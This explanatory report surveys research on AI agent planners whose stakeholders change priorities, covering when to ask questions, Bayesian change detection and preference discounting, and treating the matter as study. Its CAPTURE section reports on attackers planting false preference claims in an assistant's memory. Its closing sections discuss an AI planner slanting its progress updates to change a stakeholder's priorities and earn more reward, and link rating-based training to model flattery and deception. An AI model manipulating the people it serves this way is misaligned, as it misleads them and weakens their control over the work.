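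The study supplies missing information, but nobody's preferences change during it, so applying its curves to changed priorities is an inference. A missing goal was already the goal on the first day, so every action taken without it was at risk. When a stakeholder re-ranks speed and quality on day four, the work of the first three days was right when the workers did it, and asking on day one would not have revealed the change. It seems reasonable to expect a change that requires a different plan to have the same effect as a missing goal, with time counted from the change.

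Experiments in which users amend their requests have had mixed results. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web-browsing agents with additions, corrections and retractions. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47% of 165 tasks when the update came a fifth of the way through, and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate fell from 47% to 42% with the later update. The researchers think Opus, the stronger model, could reuse what it had already done.

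Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, changed maths and programming problems while models were still reasoning about them. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the change came late. Many failures happened because the model treated the update as unreliable and continued with the original problem. Adding a sentence that confirmed the update had come from the user removed the loss on the easier maths problems, but not on the harder ones. The models were mostly small and open-weight, but the remedy adds only one sentence. A planner that passes a new priority to its workers can state that the stakeholder has confirmed it.

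### When language models choose to ask

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each model 100 times on office tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers had told all three in the prompt that information might be missing and that they should use the tool, so these figures may overstate how often the models would ask without those instructions.

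The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time. For goals, 43% looks late compared with the MCP-Atlas results. But on TheAgentCompany itself, supplying the goal made no clear difference at any point, because the tasks were so hard that even agents with full instructions usually failed. Asking more was not associated with more success either. Claude succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, although other differences between the models could explain that gap. All three models have since been superseded.

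The timing of questions is harder to judge in ordinary use because nobody knows the right moment to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments.

### Several agents, one person to answer

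A planner with a team of workers may have several questions for the same stakeholder at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this. Each agent has one task and lacks one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. In each period, the agent can search existing records for the requirement or do work that doesn't depend on it. The agent can also send the stakeholder a question, keep searching or working while it waits, and withdraw the question if a search succeeds. The stakeholder is available in each period with a fixed probability, and answers one question when available. A central controller chooses all the agents' actions to minimize the total cost of delays, searches, notifications and answers.

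Searching becomes less attractive with each failure. Let p be the probability that the records contain the requirement, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ ÷ [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.8, the first search succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If it fails, the second succeeds with probability

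0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.048 ÷ 0.76 = 0.063

The chance falls from 24% to about 6% because the failure is evidence that the requirement isn't in the records at all. For the market report, the planner might search the stakeholder's calendar for a new board meeting date. If the stakeholder has changed their mind without writing anything down, p is zero and the planner can only ask.

Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask, even though it can keep busy without asking. Suppose the person is always available, and a period of delay, a notification and an answer each carry a penalty of 1. A search carries a penalty of 0.1 and has a 50% chance of success, and a second search would be pointless.

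| | Ask first | Search first, then ask if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.0 | 1.1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.6 |
| One period of other work | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.0 | 1.1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.1 |

If the agent has no other work to do, it should search rather than ask, because a search takes no longer than waiting for an answer and may save the person's time. If it has one period of work left, it can ask and do that work while the person answers, finishing in one period, whereas searching first would delay the work. In wider tests that allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of settings.

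Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase the number of answers a person gives. In one of the paper's examples, this option lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, because agents could ask early without giving up the search. Counting questions is therefore a poor way to judge whether a planner uses the person's attention well.

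#### Why the agents cannot be ranked one at a time

When several questions are waiting, an obvious method is to give each one a priority score based on its own task, then answer the highest. Wang and colleagues show that no such score is always optimal. In their example, the person is always available and none of the agents has other work:

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search finds the requirement |
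|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If A and B are the only tasks, the person should answer A first, because A is urgent and B can wait with little harm. The total cost is then 6.10, compared with 6.14 for answering B first. If C is added, the person should answer B first, for a total cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C still needing the person, but if the person answers B while A's agent searches, there is a 75% chance that only C is left. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score calculated for each task separately can't give the right order in both.

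Computing the best policy exactly is practical only for a few tasks, so the paper's method solves each task on its own and then each pair of tasks sharing one person. The extra cost of sharing is the pair's "price of shared attention". Suppose two agents can only wait for the person, their delays cost 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, at a cost of 1 each, so the price is 2. The method adds these prices to the tasks' separate costs and chooses the action with the lowest estimated total.

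Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method cost 0.07% more than the optimum on average and 1.87% more at worst. It cost 18% less than always asking and 29% less than searching once and then asking. Most of that saving came from weighing searches, questions and work for each agent, since a policy that did this but ignored the other agents cost only about 1% more. Coordination matters more in larger teams, where the difference reached 12% with 48 tasks.

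The researchers also had language-model agents choose suppliers in groups of four tasks. When searches were expensive and the person was available only a quarter of the time, coordination saved 11% on average compared with ignoring the other agents. It saved nothing when searches were equally expensive but the person was always available. Each setting had only ten groups and the results varied widely, although the 11% is close to the 9% that the model predicts.

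Several assumptions limit what a project planner can take from this. One is that the controller knows or can estimate every probability. Another is that every answer and successful search is correct, whereas a planner that searches its records may find last week's priorities. A third is that the person answers one question at a time and is equally likely to be available in any period, but real managers often answer several messages in one sitting. A fourth is that each answer helps only one task. A question about speed and depth could settle what the analyst, the interviewer and the writer should all do, so the planner should ask it once for all three.

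### What to do until the answer arrives

An agent in this model never acts on a guess, but a project planner can. While waiting for an answer, the planner can therefore do work that every plan needs, continue with a stated default, or stop.

Suppose the stakeholder will answer in a day, and the planner still sees a 30% chance that the new weights apply. A day's delay lowers the score by 0.022 under the old weights and 0.067 under the new ones. If the answer is "speed", a day spent on work that only Thorough needs is wasted, along with any money committed to that work.

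| What workers do that day | Loss if the old weights hold | Loss if the new weights hold | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data that every plan needs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra analysis for Thorough | 0 | 0.067 | 0.020 |
| Interviews for Thorough, with $5,000 paid in advance | 0 | 0.133 | 0.040 |
| Nothing | 0.022 | 0.067 | 0.036 |

Shared work still comes first. When it runs out, continuing the analysis is better than stopping, because if the stakeholder now prioritizes speed, the day is lost either way. Stopping is slightly better than paying for the interviews. The planner might therefore write, "I'm continuing with the full analysis, but I won't book the interviews until you reply." This tells the stakeholder what will happen if they don't reply, and it commits no money until they do.

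Some systems build this division into their software. *Nexus* (2026), which runs AI agents across cloud services and devices, lets independent operations continue while a question is pending but holds back any action that needs the person's consent. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) states that rules for handing over control must now account for reversibility, permissions and human availability, among other factors.

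The planner also needs to decide how long to wait. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first appeared in 2002) describes a research group that used software assistants to manage its meetings. At first, an assistant that referred a decision to its user waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another put off a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

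Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a planned sequence, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting once to allow more time for a reply, and then deciding. To choose a sequence, the assistant weighs how good each party's decision would be, how soon the user is likely to reply, how much waiting would harm the team, and how disruptive postponing would be. It should take a decision back when the expected harm of waiting longer outweighs the benefit of having the user decide.

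For the market report, suppose there is no shared work left, switching is still free, and going ahead would permanently commit the planner to Thorough. The answer is worth 0.093, and each idle day loses 0.036 on average. The planner should wait if it expects a reply in two days, for a loss of 0.071, but not if it expects one in three, for a loss of 0.107. If the daily chance of a reply and the daily loss from waiting stay constant, this comparison never changes, so a planner that was right to wait at first is right to keep waiting. A time limit makes sense when one of them changes, for instance because the board meeting is getting close or a long silence suggests that the stakeholder is on holiday.

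Buying time could mean paying the interview company a small fee to hold its slots. Scerri and colleagues find that buying time is most valuable when the chance of a reply is moderate. The extra time is hardly needed if the user is about to answer, and it is wasted if the user is unlikely to answer at all.

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a design for AI agents that do scientific work, lets a worker check whether anyone is attending to its question and stop spending if nobody is. The worker saves its work before asking, so the job can resume from a known point. Each question comes with a set of choices, a recommendation and the relevant facts, and changing the choices creates a new offer. A market report planner should also treat changed choices as a new offer. If it offered a short report on day two and the stakeholder replies "the short one" on day five, that offer has expired,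 and the planner should send the remaining options with their new dates.

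## Noticing that priorities have changed

The calculations so far used an assumed 30% chance that the market report's stakeholder had new priorities. In practice, the planner has to estimate that chance from messages, edits and silences, which often have other explanations.

### Five things that look alike

| What happened | Example from the market report | What the planner should do |
|---|---|---|
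| A real preference change | The stakeholder reads the first chapter and decides that an early report matters more than a deep one | Record the new weights with a date and rank the plans again |
| New facts, same preferences | Half of the people due for interviews withdraw | Keep the weights and rescore the plans |
| A corrected misunderstanding | "By quality I meant accurate figures, not more interviews" | Correct the record from day one and check earlier decisions that relied on it |
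| A passing remark | "I'll be glad when this is done" | Keep the plan and treat the remark as weak evidence |
| A message from someone without standing | A sales director copied into the thread asks for the report by Friday | Leave the weights alone and tell the stakeholder about the request |

If the interview withdrawals cut the Thorough plan's quality score from 0.95 to 0.6, its total under the old weights falls from 0.67 to 0.46, below the other three plans' 0.48. A planner that mistook this for a change in priorities and lowered the quality weight would choose correctly for now, but it would choose the wrong plan if the interviewees came back.

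Unlike a real change in priorities, a corrected misunderstanding may mean that earlier work was wrong from the start. It is also not evidence of how often the stakeholder changes their mind.

Facts and preferences are sometimes hard to separate. Suppose the board moves its meeting up to Thursday. The stakeholder always wanted the report before the meeting, so only a fact has changed, but the planner's speed weight of 0.2 is now out of date. The planner can handle this better if it recorded the reason for the weight as well as the number.

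Someone without the authority to change priorities may still bring useful facts. If the sales director mentions a new meeting date, the planner should check the calendar. Claims about what the stakeholder wants may also come from text in the web pages and shared files that an agent reads.

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, trained a system to tell genuine changes from passing remarks and from false claims that somebody has planted in an assistant's memory. It stores lasting preferences, preferences tied to one setting, and goals for the current session in separate layers. When a new statement conflicts with the record, the system can keep the old belief, replace it, add a new one, limit the old one to a particular setting, hold the claim until something confirms it, or ask the user. These are its results on 480 test episodes, mostly written by language models:

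| Method | Genuine changes followed | Harmless remarks wrongly stored | Planted claims that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the newest statement | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Accept only what arrives through the user's own channel | 74.1% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| *CAPTURE* | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% |

Favouring the newest statement follows slightly more genuine changes than *CAPTURE* does but stores over four times as many harmless remarks. *CAPTURE*'s advantage on planted claims is less secure, because attackers who adapted to the system raised their success rate to 24.7%, about the same as against the channel rule. A simpler model trained on the same labelled examples followed 82.1% of genuine changes and stored 12.4% of harmless remarks, so much of the benefit came from the examples. A planner would probably need examples from its own kind of work.

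Being able to limit a preference to one setting is also useful for reports, because "keep it short" may refer only to the covering email. When users wanted different things in different settings, *CAPTURE* correctly narrowed the preference in 71% of cases, compared with 4% for a system that replaces old statements with new ones.

### Tracking a change through ambiguous messages

Many messages fit more than one row of the first table. "When can I see a draft?" may come from a stakeholder who now cares most about speed, or from one who is simply curious. Bayesian filtering handles this by keeping a running probability, b, that the priorities have changed. At each check-in, the planner updates b in two steps.

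1. It allows for a change since the last check-in: prior = b + (1 − b) × h, where h is the chance of a change per check-in.
2. It takes account of the message: new b = prior × S ÷ [prior × S + (1 − prior) × Q], where S and Q are the chances of seeing that message from a speed-first and a quality-first stakeholder.

Suppose h is 0.1, and the stakeholder asks for a draft at 60% of check-ins when speed comes first and at 20% when quality does. (These numbers are invented.) The planner starts out certain of the old weights. After the first request:

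b = 0.1 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 ÷ 0.24 = 0.25

Before the second check-in, the prior rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325. After a second request:

b = 0.325 × 0.6 ÷ (0.325 × 0.6 + 0.675 × 0.2) = 0.195 ÷ 0.33 = 0.59

When switching is free, Fast becomes the better plan once b passes 0.38. The planner should therefore stay with Thorough after one request and switch after two, unless it asks first.

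Silence is also evidence of a stakeholder's priorities, because speed-first stakeholders say nothing about a draft at 40% of check-ins, while quality-first stakeholders say nothing at 80%. If two quiet check-ins follow the two requests, b, the probability that the stakeholder is speed-first, falls to 0.46 and then 0.35, and Thorough is the better plan again. If the quiet check-ins come before the requests, b ends at 0.71. A method that assumes fixed preferences would give the same answer for both orders.

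That assumption is common in research on how language models infer preferences. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, tested models that watched a user choose flights over five rounds and had to work out how much the user cared about price, duration, stops and departure time. An untrained model matched the ideal Bayesian recommendation about as often as chance (one time in three). Training on the users' true choices raised the match to 69%, and training on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant raised it to 84%. But the users' preferences never changed, and the trained models did equally well when the researchers shuffled the evidence. The order of the evidence doesn't matter when preferences are fixed, but a planner needs it to track a change.

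The filter also treats each message as separate evidence. But if the planner ignored the first request for a draft, the second may be only a reminder, which is equally likely under either set of weights. In that case b stays at 0.325 and Thorough remains the better plan. A planner should therefore respond to the first request before treating another as new evidence.

The example is easy because there are only two possible sets of weights. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives a more general method that does not require the new values in advance. It tracks the "run length", the time since the last change. At each step, every possible run length either grows by one or drops to zero, and predictions for a run use only the data collected since it began. If h, the chance of a change at each check-in, is 0.1, runs last ten check-ins on average. The method suits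 long series, such as the 4,050 measurements from a drilled well used to demonstrate it in the paper. A market report might have six check-ins, too few to learn new weights, so the planner has to start with good guesses about what else the stakeholder might want.

### Reacting to noise and reacting late

The value of h determines which mistakes the planner makes. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes that a higher value makes detection more sensitive. In the next table, we assume that the requests for a draft begin at the first check-in.

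| Chance of change per check-in (h) | Belief after 1, 2 and 3 requests | Requests in a row before Fast wins | Chance that a quality-first stakeholder sends that many | Chance that a speed-first stakeholder does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06, 0.20, 0.45 | 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.25, 0.59, 0.84 | 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 0.56, 0.87, 0.97 | 1 | 20% | 60% |

With h at 0.3, one in five quality-first stakeholders would lose their deep report because they asked an innocent question at the first check-in. With h at 0.02, the planner rarely makes that mistake, but it needs three requests in a row before it responds to a real change in priorities. Mistakenly delivering Fast loses 0.19, and mistakenly delivering Thorough loses 0.31. The threshold of 0.38 balances those losses, but it can't correct for a bad estimate of h.

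A high h can even make the planner switch when the stakeholder says nothing. At 0.3, it would switch to Fast after six quiet check-ins, because the assumed chance of a change raises its belief that priorities have changed faster than silence lowers it. At 0.1, silence alone never takes that belief above about 0.11. But a single request after three quiet check-ins raises it to 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the same request at the first check-in. That makes some sense, since the stakeholder has had longer to reconsider, but it also means that an error in h matters more as the job goes on.

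### Giving old evidence less weight

A planner that discounts old evidence doesn't need to estimate h. A sliding window keeps only the latest observations, such as the last ten. Exponential weighting keeps every observation but multiplies its weight by a fixed factor below one for each step into the past.

Suppose a stakeholder has chosen Thorough over Fast ten times and then starts choosing Fast. The table shows the estimated probability that the stakeholder prefers Fast.

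| Method | After one Fast choice | After three |
|---|---|---|
| Window of ten | 10% | 30% |
| Factor of 0.9 | 15% | 36% |
| Factor of 0.5 | 50% | 88% |

The discount factor plays much the same role as h. At 0.5, a single unusual choice brings the estimate to even odds, while at 0.9 three consistent choices are not enough to do so. Discounting also continues when a stakeholder's priorities are stable, so the planner keeps losing good evidence about them.

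Son and colleagues built exponential weighting into direct preference optimization, a common way to train a language model on pairs of responses that people have compared. Their version, called non-stationary direct preference optimization, minimizes

loss = − Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(τ × m)

The sum covers all the comparisons. T is the present, t is when somebody made the comparison, and γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. The margin m measures how much training has raised the model's probability of giving the preferred response, relative to the rejected one. The constant τ scales the margin, and the logistic function σ turns the result into a probability. Training pushes the model towards the preferred responses, and recent comparisons have the most influence. With γ at 0.95, a comparison from the latest step has full weight and one from 20 steps earlier has a weight of 0.36. Setting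 γ to 1 gives the standard method.

To test discounting, the researchers used one scoring model to label data from before a chosen moment and another to label data from after it, then trained Llama 2 on the result. When the change came late and affected most comparisons, models trained with discounting ranked up to 20 percentage points more of the test pairs correctly than models trained the standard way. When preferences were stable, the two methods did equally well. Writing the time of each comparison into the prompt made no meaningful difference, so a planner should not assume that a language model will discount old messages just because they carry dates. For one dataset, however, the researchers set γ with a formula that used the true date of the change, which a planner would not know.

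The method still tracks preference as a single score rather than as separate weights for speed, cost and quality, so it discounts every old comparison, including those that show how much the stakeholder cares about accurate figures.

### Forgetting only what has changed

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system that chooses among responses from different language models and learns from the user's rating of the one it picked. A small neural network predicts each rating, and a matrix records how much evidence supports predictions about each combination of features. Ordinarily, confidence in these predictions only grows. This system lowers it after a surprisingly bad prediction, but only for the features behind that prediction, so it starts trying alternatives where those features are involved and leaves the rest alone.

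"Surprisingly bad" means worse than the user's recent average, which the system updates after every rating:

new average error = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

If the average error is 0.1 and the next prediction is wrong by 0.5, the new error triggers selective forgetting and the average jumps to 0.38. The system explores more for that user when the average is higher, then explores less as its predictions improve and the average falls.

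The main tests used ratings from a dataset of 1,500 people. To simulate a change in preferences, the researchers reversed some users' ratings, so that the response a person had liked best became the one they liked least. When half of the users had their ratings reversed, *PEARL* averaged a reward of 0.641 out of 1. The best competing neural method averaged 0.616, a system that never explored averaged 0.601, and the best sliding window averaged 0.560, barely above random choice at 0.542. When preferences were stable, *PEARL* and the system that never explored scored almost the same, at 0.681 and 0.684.

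These results support selective forgetting less directly than they seem to. The tests reversed all of a person's ratings, so they do not show what happens when somebody changes how much speed matters but still wants accurate figures. The potential benefit also depends on how many dimensions there are. According to the paper's analysis, uniform forgetting creates about d ÷ s times as much uncertainty as necessary when s of d dimensions have changed. That is about 26 times when 5 of the network's 128 dimensions change, but only three times when one of three objectives changes.

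Still, the idea is easy to apply to a planner's records. The planner can store each objective's weight with its own date and evidence. When a message casts doubt on the speed weight, it can then reopen the trade-offs that involve speed without questioning the requirement that the figures match last year's. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also prove that no fixed rate of exploration is best for both stable and changing users. A planner faces a similar problem with h, and could raise it temporarily after an unexpected message.

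### Remembering an old preference and failing to update it

All these methods need evidence about the preference, and sometimes the only evidence is an event in the user's life. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but never says so. An assistant that keeps asking her Socratic questions remembers her earlier preference but has not updated it to reflect her new role.

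Li and colleagues wrote a benchmark to separate remembering a preference from noticing that it has changed. It gives a model six months of simulated conversation, about 4,300 turns, and asks which of five responses suits the user now. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong responses fits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated response 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average. Both gaps are small, and the models also scored low on unchanged preferences, which shows that remembering was difficult too. The benchmark includes only questions that five models got wrong without the history, which lowers every score.

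A follow-up test gives stronger evidence of a failure to update. For 200 questions, the researchers removed everything except the relevant conversations, which should have made remembering easy. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 28.5% to 27.0%, and Gemini 4 Argon's fell from 63.5% to 58.0%. Adding one sentence stating the change then raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. Searching the history for relevant turns didn't help either. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% with a standard keyword search, because a conversation about a promotion shares few words with a question about discussion style.

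For the market report, the equivalent event might be a message that the company has hired a new finance director. A planner that searches its records for the word "cost" would miss that message. It could instead keep a short list of events that might affect each objective and review the weights when one occurs.

It should not assume that the weights have changed, though. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six related preferences before and after an event they had planned. Only 17.5% of 470 events were followed by a large change, which the researchers defined as a move of at least three points on a seven-point scale for two to five of the six preferences. This rate is for personal events over two weeks, so a company can't use it as h for a project, but it could measure its own rate from past jobs in the same way.

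### Changes within a single task

Li and colleagues simulate months of conversation, and Hossain and colleagues model assistants that work with the same user for weeks. *PEARL* learns from repeated ratings by many users. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), where agents book travel and order deliveries for 56 simulated users, preferences appear, disappear or shift only between tasks. No one has tested whether methods that work at this scale would detect a change halfway through a single report. A week-long job offers fewer observations, and the planner may have spent money on the old plan before a second sign of the change appears.

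Some newer benchmarks change the request during a task. In the web-browsing tests by Zou and colleagues, users announce each change. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) has simulated customers switch goals mid-conversation in 315 banking, retail and airline tasks, and measures how quickly agents recover. A customer who stops asking about a refund and starts asking about a new card has obviously changed goals. Neither benchmark tests whether an agent notices when a user starts to care more about speed and less about quality without saying so.

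### How much a plain statement should count

A stakeholder may say "depth still matters most" but keep asking for drafts. The planner then has to decide how much to trust the statement over the behaviour.

There are good reasons to trust the statement. The stakeholder has the authority to set priorities, and a planner that overrides them on a hunch takes that authority away. Models also handle stated priorities better than implied ones. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that language models followed preferences best when users stated them directly, less well when other context surrounded them, and worst when users only implied them. The result of adding a single sentence in *HorizonBench* is consistent with this.

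People seldom announce that their priorities have changed. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes explicit signals as informative but sparse, so developers often rely on inferred ones. Stated priorities also go out of date, and some were never accurate. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy compared what people said they valued in a response with the size of the system's prediction errors after a reversal. They expected larger errors where a stated preference really drove the ratings. Five of the eight stated preferences showed this pattern, though weakly. Creativity and personalisation showed no relationship, and for "values" the relationship was slightly negative.

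*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines physical corrections with spoken remarks to learn people's preferences for how robots and semi-autonomous cars should behave. When a person nudges the steering wheel and says "stay away from the cones", one language model identifies which features the remark concerns. A second estimates how much the weights of those features should change and gives a confidence level for the estimate. The system then combines this estimate with the evidence from the nudge, so a specific remark counts for more than a vague "stay away!" The method reduced errors in the learned weights by over 70% compared with using corrections alone or with simpler ways of combining the two signals. It shows how to weigh the signals but not how to detect a change in priorities, because it assumes that preferences stay fixed within an episode.

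A simplified version for the market report would weight each estimate by one over its squared standard error. Suppose a clear statement suggests raising the speed weight by 0.4, with a standard error of 0.1, while the stakeholder's behaviour suggests 0.1, with a standard error of 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.34, close to the statement. If the statement is vague and its standard error is 0.4, the combined estimate is 0.16, closer to the behaviour.

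For a planner, though, averaging seems wrong when the stakeholder has spoken clearly. Someone who says "speed now comes first" should not get a compromise because last week's messages sounded patient. The planner should apply a clear, current statement at once to the objectives it names and leave the others as they were. It should use inferred signals mainly to decide when to ask and which work to postpone, and change the plan on inference alone only if the stakeholder can't be reached and the belief has passed the threshold. (If the planner's own behaviour may have prompted the change, it has a further reason to be careful.)

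A statement should still count for less over time, and the filter can represent this. If the stakeholder says on Monday that depth matters most, the planner sets b to zero. With h at 0.1 and daily check-ins, a request for a draft on Tuesday raises b to 0.25, and another on Wednesday raises it to 0.59. By then the planner has good reason to mention Monday's statement and ask whether it still holds, but not to act as though the stakeholder had withdrawn it.

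## Judging whether the planner should act on a change

By now the planner may be fairly sure that the market report's stakeholder puts speed first. Before it switches plans, it should still check whether its own messages produced the new priority and whether the person asking for the change has the right to redirect the work.

### How a planner can change what someone wants

The planner chooses what the stakeholder hears about the work. An update that the job is two days behind draws attention to the deadline, while one about a surprising answer from the first interviews makes more interviews look worthwhile. Even if both updates are true, either could change how the stakeholder weighs cost, speed and quality.

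Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process describes one decision maker that moves between states by taking actions, with a fixed reward function that scores every step. A DR-MDP has a family of reward functions instead. Its five parts are ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

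- S is the set of states, such as which chapters are finished.
- Θ is the set of mental states the person might be in. Each one, θ, covers everything that affects how the person judges the work, including beliefs and moods. In the market report, one θ stands for the old weights and another for the new ones.
- A is the set of actions, including the messages the planner sends.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′ and mental state θ′. This is how the planner's actions can alter preferences.
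- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward for a step, as judged by someone in mental state θ.

In an ordinary process, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. In a DR-MDP, the best policy can depend on which θ is used to evaluate the reward. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every θ the person could reach. The market report is normatively ambiguous because Thorough scores higher under the old weights and Fast scores higher under the new ones.

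Suppose the planner's developers reward it for the stakeholder's approval at delivery. If its updates are balanced, the stakeholder keeps the old weights, and the planner delivers Thorough and gets a reward of 0.67. If it hints in every update that competitors are about to publish, the weights move to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the planner delivers Fast and gets 0.68. The hints raise the planner's reward by 0.01 but lower the report's score by 0.19 under the stakeholder's original weights.

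The planner has a stronger incentive to change the stakeholder's priorities when the work is going badly. If half of the interviewees withdraw, as in the earlier example, the highest possible score from a stakeholder who still puts quality first is 0.48, which Fast achieves. If the planner has talked that stakeholder into caring about speed, Fast scores 0.68 for the same report. Training can encourage this without any developer intending it, because it reinforces whatever kind of update tends to come before high ratings.

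A stakeholder who cares about only one thing is also easier to please. The best plan can score as low as 0.52 when the weights are close to equal, but Fast scores 0.9 when all the weight is on speed.

Planning further ahead can give an AI system more reward for changing a person's preferences. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show a man conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but seeing it changes his preferences so that he scores each later one +100. Over three or more steps, the system earns the most total reward by converting him. The researchers also prove a more general result for a simplified case with two sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. Suppose a system scores each step by the person's preferences at the time and adds up the scores. If the best achievable average reward is higher after the change, the system will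 always cause the change, given a long enough horizon.

Short planning horizons also cause problems, because they leave out later harm. In the paper's example, clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead always chooses it. A planner with the same horizon would send an overoptimistic update because it pleases the stakeholder today.

### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

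Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give such a system. The table applies them to the market report. It assumes that the stakeholder would keep the old weights if the updates were not slanted, and that only the finished report earns a reward.

| Objective | Preferences that judge the work | What the planner does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at each step | Slants its updates and delivers Fast | Pays for influence that makes later steps easier to please |
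| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end, applied to the whole job | Slants its updates and delivers Fast | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those the person holds at the start | Delivers Thorough, even if the stakeholder later has good reason to want speed | Locks in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held without the system | Delivers Thorough, even if reading chapter one has changed the stakeholder's mind | Gives up on helping people to think again |
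| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each step, which the system must leave on their natural course | Withholds chapter one if it might change the stakeholder's mind | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, applied to the next step only | Sends whatever pleases today and never starts slow interviews | Limits what the system can do and can still reward influence |
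| Privileged reward | One set that somebody declares correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could reach | Depends on what counts as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Some of these objectives resemble ones already in use. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to optimizing the real-time reward, because they count clicks as they happen. The usual way of training language models on human ratings comes close to optimizing the final reward, because people rate a response after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this training may help explain flattery and deception by such models.

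Judging by initial preferences can also reward influence, even though it seems safe. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life that he then dislikes, and keeps him there. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that systems that hold people to their past preferences become increasingly misaligned as circumstances change.

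ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every reachable set of preferences. Among the policies that pass, it picks one for which no alternative is better under some preferences without being worse under others. For the market report, the result depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means producing no report, both Fast and Thorough pass and the rule doesn't settle which to choose. If it means continuing with Thorough, the rule excludes every switch, because each alternative is worse under the old weights.

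Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They assume that the system knows exactly how preferences change, so better measurement would not remove the problem. However, their examples are deliberately tiny, and show that each objective can fail but not how often. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

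### Honest information and ordinary persuasion

Now suppose a competitor really is about to publish, and the planner says so. The stakeholder shifts to speed, the planner delivers Fast, and every number is the same as in the slanted case, but most people would call this influence helpful. Carroll and colleagues say of their own examples that a different story can make influence look desirable while the mathematics stays the same. To judge its influence, the planner therefore has to consider whether what it said was true, relevant and reasonably complete, as well as the weights and rewards.

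A planner that tried to have no influence on the stakeholder's priorities would often do harm. If it hid the competitor's launch to keep those priorities "natural", it would withhold the most important fact in the decision. Silence can change priorities too, since a stakeholder who hears nothing for a week may start to worry about the deadline. And some services, such as tutoring and therapy, exist largely to change people.

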